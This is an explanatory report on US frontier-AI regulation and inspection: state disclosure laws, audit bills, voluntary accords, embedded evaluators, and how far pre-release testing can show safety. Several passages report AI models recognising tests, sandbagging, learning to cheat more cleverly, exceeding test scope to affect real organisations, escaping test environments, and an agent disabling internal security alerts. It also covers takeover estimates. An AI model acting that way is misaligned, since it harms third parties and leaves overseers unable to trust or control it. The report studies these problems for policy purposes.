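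According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), only the Illinois law, of the three state laws, required outside audits as of June. The audits will be annual and begin in 2028. DLA Piper also described a Virginia law on verification organisations. In September 2026, California adopted standards for auditors and a registry of evaluators. These laws determine who may call themselves a qualified auditor, which will matter whether or not Congress requires companies to hire one.

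On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override state laws weaker than the federal rules and keep stronger ones. She had not released the text by November 26, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Under that requirement, an auditor would have to examine how a company uses Heron to build Heron's successor, which testing Heron alone would not reveal.

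A floor can be hard to apply. If a state law required weaker audits than the federal law but covered many more companies, a court might have to decide whether the state law was more protective. The change also makes the bill harder for Obernolte to support, because he wanted to override state laws from the start. He had not signed on to the new version by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. Representative Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill. Trahan will probably find it easier to pass a floor through the next House than to win the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

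### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic published a draft bill in October 2026 that relied on registered evaluators and left the decision to stop a model to a court. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation in more general terms. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or deploying it internally, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". The government could block models that failed independent testing. Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

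These ideas would give auditors more to do than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. During the waiting period, for instance, an embedded evaluator could check whether engineers were keeping the new model out of their research, while an auditor who visited twice a year could easily miss a violation. The ideas would also burden Anthropic less than its rivals, since the company says it already does many of these things voluntarily. This gives legislators a reason to get advice from evaluators Anthropic doesn't pay or host, though it isn't an argument against the rules.

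Critics quoted by Common Dreams mostly argued that the plan was too weak. AI safety experts said it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If Casar is right that such systems cannot be made safe, an auditor's report would at best confirm the danger. But a ban would also need inspectors to determine whether a company had violated it.

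### Evaluators already inside the companies

Some independent auditing already happens by agreement. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as an employee. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

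METR's position is weaker than that of bank examiners, who work for the government and whom banks cannot turn away, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. The promise not to veto is still valuable because it lets METR publish conclusions the company dislikes. But redactions can remove important information. The public version of METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report left out examples that had lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

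OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

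With four specialists, OpenAI has more kinds of expertise on site than Anthropic has with METR's six people. But the agreed scope of their work can leave gaps between them, and perhaps none of them is responsible for the overall judgment that the FRONTIER Act would require from a licensed auditor. Delaying a warning can also do as much damage as redacting it. A warning about Heron published two months after the launch would be too late for the customers who had relied on it.

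Under the bill, the government would receive the auditor's findings at the same time as the company, officials could overrule a redaction, and the company would have 30 days to publish. Under the voluntary agreements, outsiders see only what the developer agrees to show them, and no statute would stop either company from ending its arrangement after a report it disliked.

The September accord between Trump and the companies is even weaker on these points. The Associated Press reported that it left open the possibility of future regulation but relied mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". No federal law sets qualifications for the external auditor that each signer is due to hire.

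## The case for disclosure, voluntary checks and action after harm

Lawmakers who require inspections have to decide what inspectors will look for. Supporters of disclosure and voluntary checks doubt that anyone can yet do this well for frontier models. They would have developers publish what they know, or agree to let outsiders examine their models, and would leave the courts to deal with any harm.

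Some supporters of these approaches want the law to require disclosure from developers, as California's does. Others prefer agreements between the government and the companies, and many of them regard the state disclosure laws as a burden.

### Reasons to hold back

A legal pass mark needs an agreed measure, and most of the risks that worry legislators don't have one. For example, NIST is still collecting comments on how to measure uplift. A weak test could do harm, because a company whose model had passed could cite the government's verdict when customers asked whether the model was safe.

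Tests and thresholds also go out of date. Critics of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that used a computing threshold, worried that it would come to cover routine work, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Only a handful of models now exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in state laws, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Published reports would still be manageable at that scale, but inspecting every model would require a large agency.

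The administration worries most about China. An early draft of Trump's June 2026 order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release. Companies wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, called the president to warn that the measure would hurt the United States in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar case to Congress in September 2025, when he asked for a national policy that would prepare the country "to win the computational revolution".

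The argument about China is stronger against inspections before internal deployment than against inspections before release. A company that waits 30 days to release a model loses sales, but its engineers can use the model in the meantime to build the next one, so its technical lead may not shrink. An inspection before internal deployment, which the SAFE AI Act would require, would delay the research itself.

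Supporters of disclosure also argue that it produces the evidence needed to write good rules. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see California's law as a way to ease this dilemma. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check the claims. Legislators can then see which precautions work before making any compulsory.

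This approach will work only if the evidence is good, and most of the evidence comes from companies that benefit from looking careful. The group wants California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Waiting for evidence is also risky because the first disasters may be too large to learn from.

### Disclosure required by law

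Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed without the shutdown requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains. The new bill also dropped outside audits. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

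SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, would have to publish a safety framework explaining how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the risks of its own staff using the model. The company would have to review the framework every year.

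With each new model it would also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and states how much outside evaluators were involved. It could black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but would have to explain why. Readers could learn that Heron's developer had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, and how it judged the results. They could not rerun the tests, and another company might have used quite different ones.

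Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally quarterly, of their assessments of the risks from internal use, which the public does not see. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a libertarian defence of the law, warns that these filings may become a formality, because companies must send them even when nothing has changed. The risk is real, but the summaries are among the few regular sources of information about internal deployment that American law gives any government. If a company kept sending identical summaries after it started using a much stronger model, that would be a reason to ask questions.

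Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own framework. For the smallest company with these duties, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law does not give officials a right to test the model, so they would probably learn of a breach from an employee, an incident or an outside researcher. It protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes such reports more likely.

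New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiations aligned its thresholds and key definitions with those in California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical incidents faster than California requires. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

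New York has also created an office for the RAISE Act inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and given it power to write rules. California instead has its Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. New York can therefore correct an outdated requirement sooner, though its rules will be less predictable for companies. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it does less than California's law to protect the people most likely to notice a violation.

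| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Ball's draft statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not law |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | At least $1 billion in frontier AI research spending over 36 months |
| Outside audit | No | No | No, but must describe any use of outside assessors |
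| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general; financial regulator writes rules | Federal Trade Commission |

John Bailey defends this kind of law in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Companies have begun to accept the idea too. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which adds audits, and published a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states.

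Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Foundation for American Innovation, drafted a federal version in 2025. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* opens with findings that tort law, under which victims sue for damages, is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to govern AI. The largest developers would publish safety frameworks, including the conditions under which they would stop training or withhold a model. His threshold is based on research spending, so it would cover a company with no sales, which SB 53's revenue test would not.

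The frameworks would also help people who sue developers. Suppose Heron's developer had promised to withhold any model that could break into hospital networks, released Heron anyway, and a criminal used it to break into a hospital's network. The hospital's lawyers could show the court the promise and argue that the company had failed to take reasonable care. Ball's draft would have the court consider who had "material control" of the system at the time, so the developer might escape liability if it had released Heron for download and the criminal had removed the safeguards.

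Lawsuits are a poor remedy for some harms, because a victim has to know that a model was responsible and be able to prove it. Ball's draft shows how hard it is to anticipate failures. Its list of critical incidents includes a model using deception to get around the developer's controls, but only "outside an evaluation context". Some of the worst incidents of 2026 took place during evaluations, though the draft might still have counted them under another heading, such as loss of control that destroys property. A gap like this is more dangerous in a licensing law, where it could lead regulators to approve a dangerous model, than in a disclosure law, where some information would be lost.

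In *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Ball complained that the word "transparency" is no longer useful because legislators now apply it to so many kinds of bill. They do so, he argued, because it sounds gentler than "regulation". Supporters of disclosure do not always oppose audits. Ball served as an adviser on *Trust but Verify*, before he joined OpenAI, and his former think tank's newsletter has praised the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors.

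### Agreements without penalties

The Trump administration favours agreements with AI developers. Its June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework with them. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it, with protections for the developer's intellectual property, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will use the model early to strengthen their defences.

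The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens could fall outside the framework. The government's 30-day window also comes before the planned release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If Heron's developer gave banks early access in March and launched publicly in June, the window could close in March, and officials would have no further right under the framework to examine changes made in between.

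The order sets no pass mark and no procedure for handling a model that worries the testers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to stop access to Anthropic's newest models, so the voluntary framework did not prevent the government from intervening.

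The September accord covers more kinds of risk. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each signer promised four layers of checks:

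- internal controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to computer systems;
- an internal team to make sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems.

The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. A company whose controls worked as designed but were too weak could therefore get a good report. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so different companies' audits will be hard to compare.

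Trump called the accord "morally binding". On December 3 the companies agreed to hire auditors, form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and the companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Being late is not deception, though a company that falsely told its customers it had an auditor might face a deception case.

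Speed is the best argument for this approach. The first deadline comes about three months after the signing, while the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act's licensed audits would each take 18 months or more to begin. Agreements are also easier to revise than statutes. However, the Federation of American Scientists notes that only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to keep voluntary commitments, and that outsiders may see little of how companies carry them out.

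Supporters of mandatory disclosure and supporters of agreements conflict directly over state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. The theory is that requiring a company to publish a report compels it to speak. If courts accepted this for safety frameworks, they would remove the basis of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Sacks's practical complaint, that states were "running in 50 different directions", applies less to these two laws because New York deliberately aligned its law with California's.

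### New York's testing centre

New York is also trying to check what companies publish. In 2026 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a state testing programme at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. They can study only what companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

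Once Heron was on sale, the scientists could still repeat the tests in its transparency report, try to break its safeguards, and check whether it behaved as the company had described. From January they will also have the frameworks that the RAISE Act requires. The company would have little power to redact or delay their findings, because it would not have granted them special access.

The scientists could not examine Heron before its launch or see how engineers were using it inside the company. They would also usually test it with its safeguards on. If Heron refused to explain how to make a nerve agent, they could not easily tell whether it was unable to or its safeguards were preventing it. The difference matters because anyone who stole the model or got round its safeguards could obtain the instructions if it was able to produce them. CAISI can often tell which is true, because it tests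 versions with reduced safeguards.

Fuller disclosure would help with part of this problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* proposes that companies publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. Under the proposal, scientists could criticise the safety cases, but no official would have to approve them. The New York scientists could look for gaps in the reasoning and rerun any tests that the public version of the model allowed. They would still have to take the company's word for results from the version without safeguards.

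## Can tests before release show that a model is safe?

If New York's scientists could examine Heron before its launch, with its safeguards off, they would learn a lot about what the model can do but much less about how it will behave once millions of people are using it. An official who has to approve or block the release needs to know both.

### What the tests measure

To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators remove a model's safeguards, give it tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network, and see how far it gets. To test the safeguards, they restore them and try to get around them, as a criminal would. To test the model's own tendencies, they give it ordinary work, often with an obstacle or a temptation, and watch whether it lies, breaks rules or exceeds its permissions when nobody has asked it to. Researchers call a model misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers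 and users did not intend.

Safeguard test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Anthropic warned in November that people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may provide it by the fifth (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt to break a safeguard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

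Tendencies are harder to test than capabilities or safeguards. If Heron breaks into the practice network, the testers know it can break into similar networks. But a model may behave well in every situation the testers thought of and badly in one they didn't. Nobody can test a model in every possible environment, as OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment*, so developers rely on a sample of them.

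An engineer who understands why a bridge stands can predict how it will behave under untested loads, but AI researchers cannot make equivalent predictions about their models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that researchers who provoke misbehaviour in stress tests cannot fully explain why it emerges or be confident of preventing it.

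Training may also hide the problem. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, makes this case in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, a developer that trains away every failure its tests find may be left with a model whose remaining failures are undetectable by those tests.

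### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Suppose testers give Heron 10,000 realistic tasks and see no serious failure. If the tasks are independent and each has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. If people used Heron 100 million times a day, there could be as many as 30,000 failures a day.

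| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate might be zero. How much they matter also depends on what counts as a failure, since a country could tolerate 30,000 bad recipes a day but not 30,000 usable designs for a pathogen.

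Developers could run 300 million trials of short conversations. If each took a minute, 10,000 copies of Heron would finish in about three weeks. However, another AI system would have to grade most of the answers, and it would make mistakes. If each trial were a task that took an agent a day, the 10,000 copies would need about 82 years.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Clinical trials miss rare side effects for the same statistical reason, but AI models also face attackers who search for inputs that make them fail. The failure rate under attack may therefore be much higher than the rate in testing.

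A single score can also hide how unreliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

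The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries they could solve every family of questions. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. One of the other models scored only 18.6%. Random errors alone would cause some of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

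The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are in everyday use, because the researchers picked questions that models had already failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the exam did not cover agents working on long tasks. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress over the previous six months. Still, the difference between the two scores affects how an inspector should interpret a safety test. If Heron fails once to design a toxin, the inspector should have it try many more times, because a criminal needs only one success. The inspector should also retest a single refusal, because the safeguard has to work every time.

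### Models that recognise tests

A failure rate measured in testing applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, and recent cards show models recognising more often that they are being tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, recorded more signs of this than in the previous model.

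Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this to improve its chances of release, to reduce monitoring, or because a person had told it to.

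However, models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is for and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that what a model believes the test is measuring partly explains the difference. Models that scored better on the test tended to behave better in real use.

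Tests that only rank models by safety can help a company choose between two versions of a model. They are less useful to an official deciding whether one model is safe enough, because that depends on how often the model will actually fail, which a ranking doesn't show.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues that its models are safe when its tests are imperfect. It covers models that Anthropic had as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and one it used only internally. On misalignment, Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of doing harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that the bad tendencies it knows about would do little harm, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Finally, it argues that monitoring and other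 safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

The last step is weaker than the others. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe hidden misalignment of this kind. Its conclusion therefore depends mostly on the models lacking either the ability or the inclination to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary by a security blogger. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

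METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published its assessment on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good tendencies, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If that criticism is right, the methods' finding of low risk offers little reassurance.

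METR called the review "relatively lightweight", and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March, its main disagreement was that models' recognition of tests might have weakened the company's assessment of their tendencies.

METR's agreement holds only for a limited time, because capabilities are growing. In November it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it much more access. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues on METR's capability team reported in *AI R&D-relevant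 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### What tests can still do

Tests can give officials good reason to keep a model off the market. In a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched the cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

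Forty-three runs were enough to find the problem. They give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% for the failure rate in that set-up. If none of the 43 runs had failed, the true rate could still have been as high as 7%. Tests are therefore much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A regulator who used them only to block releases would still catch some unsafe models. But this result does not show how Mythos 5 would behave with its safeguards on, so it could not by itself justify blocking the version that customers use.

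UK AISI repeated the test and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may only be better at spotting tests.

Supporters of testing also argue that evaluators can show what a model is unable to do more reliably than they can show that its intentions are good. If skilled testers cannot get Heron to break into a well-defended network with its safeguards off, its intentions matter much less there. METR used this reasoning in October. A model could hide an ability, but testers can counter this by retraining it on the task or offering it help, and a model that lacks the skill will keep failing.

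Tests before release work best for weaker models. A test shows a model's limits only if the model fails part of it, and Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer show limits because the models score near the top, according to rud.is. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, METR tried to measure how long the model could work on software tasks without help, but could not get a measurement. Evaluators can write harder tests, but this takes time, and the models keep improving in the meantime.

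Monitoring after release partly makes up for the limits of earlier testing, because it catches failures that no tester would have thought of. OpenAI found an agent that had disabled security alerts inside the company. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include the alerts. OpenAI also removes identifying details from real conversations and has other models continue them, which gives more realistic tests than invented conversations.

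But monitoring can also miss problems for months. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The first search had missed this incident because it did not cover some tests with internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. Rud.is also noted that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. Monitoring that slow can help fix the next model, but it comes too late if someone has already used a model to make a weapon.

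### The case for a ban

Some people conclude that no inspection is good enough for the most powerful systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Sanders argued that a driver heading for a cliff should "hit the brakes", not just slow down, according to Common Dreams. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was like Russian roulette.

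Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has large benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wants to slow development down instead, and says Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

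The point about other countries is serious because an American ban would not bind China. Its supporters need either an international agreement or a reason to think that stopping alone would still reduce the danger. Amodei's claim that companies can build powerful AI safely is harder to accept. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, so Anthropic might not find out in time even if it keeps its promise.

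Inspectors enforcing a ban would need to measure only an AI's abilities, which is easier than measuring its intentions. The harder task is deciding which abilities should trigger the ban. AI already does better than most people in much of mathematics, yet the best models still make mistakes that Kelly and colleagues chose for being absurdly simple. A ban on AI that "surpasses" human abilities would need a definition that accounts for this unevenness, or a substitute such as a limit on computing power.

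Christiano would slow AI development now, until companies and governments have the security and risk management they need to stop later, when stopping matters most. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is a judgment by someone with long experience, and other people put the risk far lower. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay whose two writers say they have no special expertise in AI, argues that there is little evidence that agents act of their own volition. It predicts that the necessary measures will be less sweeping than either side suggests. But the agents at Hugging Face did damage, and a regulator would need to predict that behaviour whether or not they acted of their own volition.

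### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from outside evaluators who used tests to forecast, before each release, how often a model would do particular harmful things in use, then compared the forecast with what monitors found a year later. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use is a start, but the company ran it on its own models. Officials could reasonably base approval on tests if the forecasts proved accurate over several generations of models, but passing would be weak evidence of safety if the forecasts kept proving wrong for new models.

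Evaluators could also take blind tests. Developers would train some models to have a hidden bad tendency and mix them with normal ones, without telling the evaluators which were which. Evaluators who caught all of 59 such models, without flagging the normal ones, would have shown with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of them, since evaluators with a 95% catch rate would catch all 59 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). In its report, Anthropic already draws on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and it concluded from that experience only that severe hidden misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". Planted tendencies may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so a good score would be encouraging but not conclusive.

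The dispute over a ban depends more on timing. In October, METR could still point to limits on what the models could do. If evaluators lose the ability to show such limits before they learn to detect bad tendencies, they will have no good grounds for telling a regulator that a more capable model is safe, and the case for banning such models will be much stronger.

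## Should inspection start at release or run throughout development?

Bills and frameworks before American lawmakers differ on when the first check should happen. Some would have officials look at a model when its developer is ready to sell it. Others would bring inspectors in before the company's own engineers use the model, or before training begins.

### Why a check at release may come too late

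Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If Heron's developer uses Heron in the same way, the model may have written much of its successor's code by the time an official examines it for release. Blocking the release then would protect customers but would not undo that work.

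Inspection at release also misses models that a company decides not to release. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The incidents of 2026 also support starting inspection before release. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom's November proposals followed dozens of cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The July attack on Hugging Face also began in a test. Even a check before internal use might not prevent such escapes, because it relies on tests, and the models escaped during testing. UK AISI's own test of Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. Inspectors should probably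 look first at the test environment. Without needing to know what the model intends, they can check whether the environment is connected to the internet, who is watching the logs and who can cut the model off.

Checks at release still have advantages. Release is a definite event, with a finished version and working safeguards to examine, and customers can't misuse a model before then. Early in training there is little to test. Internal use is also hard to define, since developers make many versions of a model and engineers may try each one briefly. A workable law might instead require a check before a model is allowed to change the company's code or reach the internet without a person approving each step.

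### Where the proposals place the check

None of the proposals below is law, and the June order is voluntary.

| Proposal | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | None | None | Up to 30 days' government access |
| American AI Security Act | None | None | Review by the National Security Agency |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | None | No fixed check; six-monthly assessments cover internal use | No fixed check; same assessments |
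| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators on site during training | Government tests | Government tests |
| California recommendations | State standards and outside testing | Same | Same |
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessment; regulator can block | Risk assessment; regulator can block; wait before building successors | Testing; regulator can block |

A California state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that licensed auditors turn state standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure would help an inspector tell when a company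 had started relying on a new model.

### Amodei's outline of November 30, 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further than the bill Anthropic had circulated in October. Four of his five principles are risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build later frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It also reports that regulators could block a training run or internal use as well as a release, that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that safety work would be exempt from it.

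Under the fifth principle, an agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds. A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold until its safety measures had improved to match.

The thresholds have no figures yet. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's June plan for a similar gap, because the plan left others to define its thresholds.

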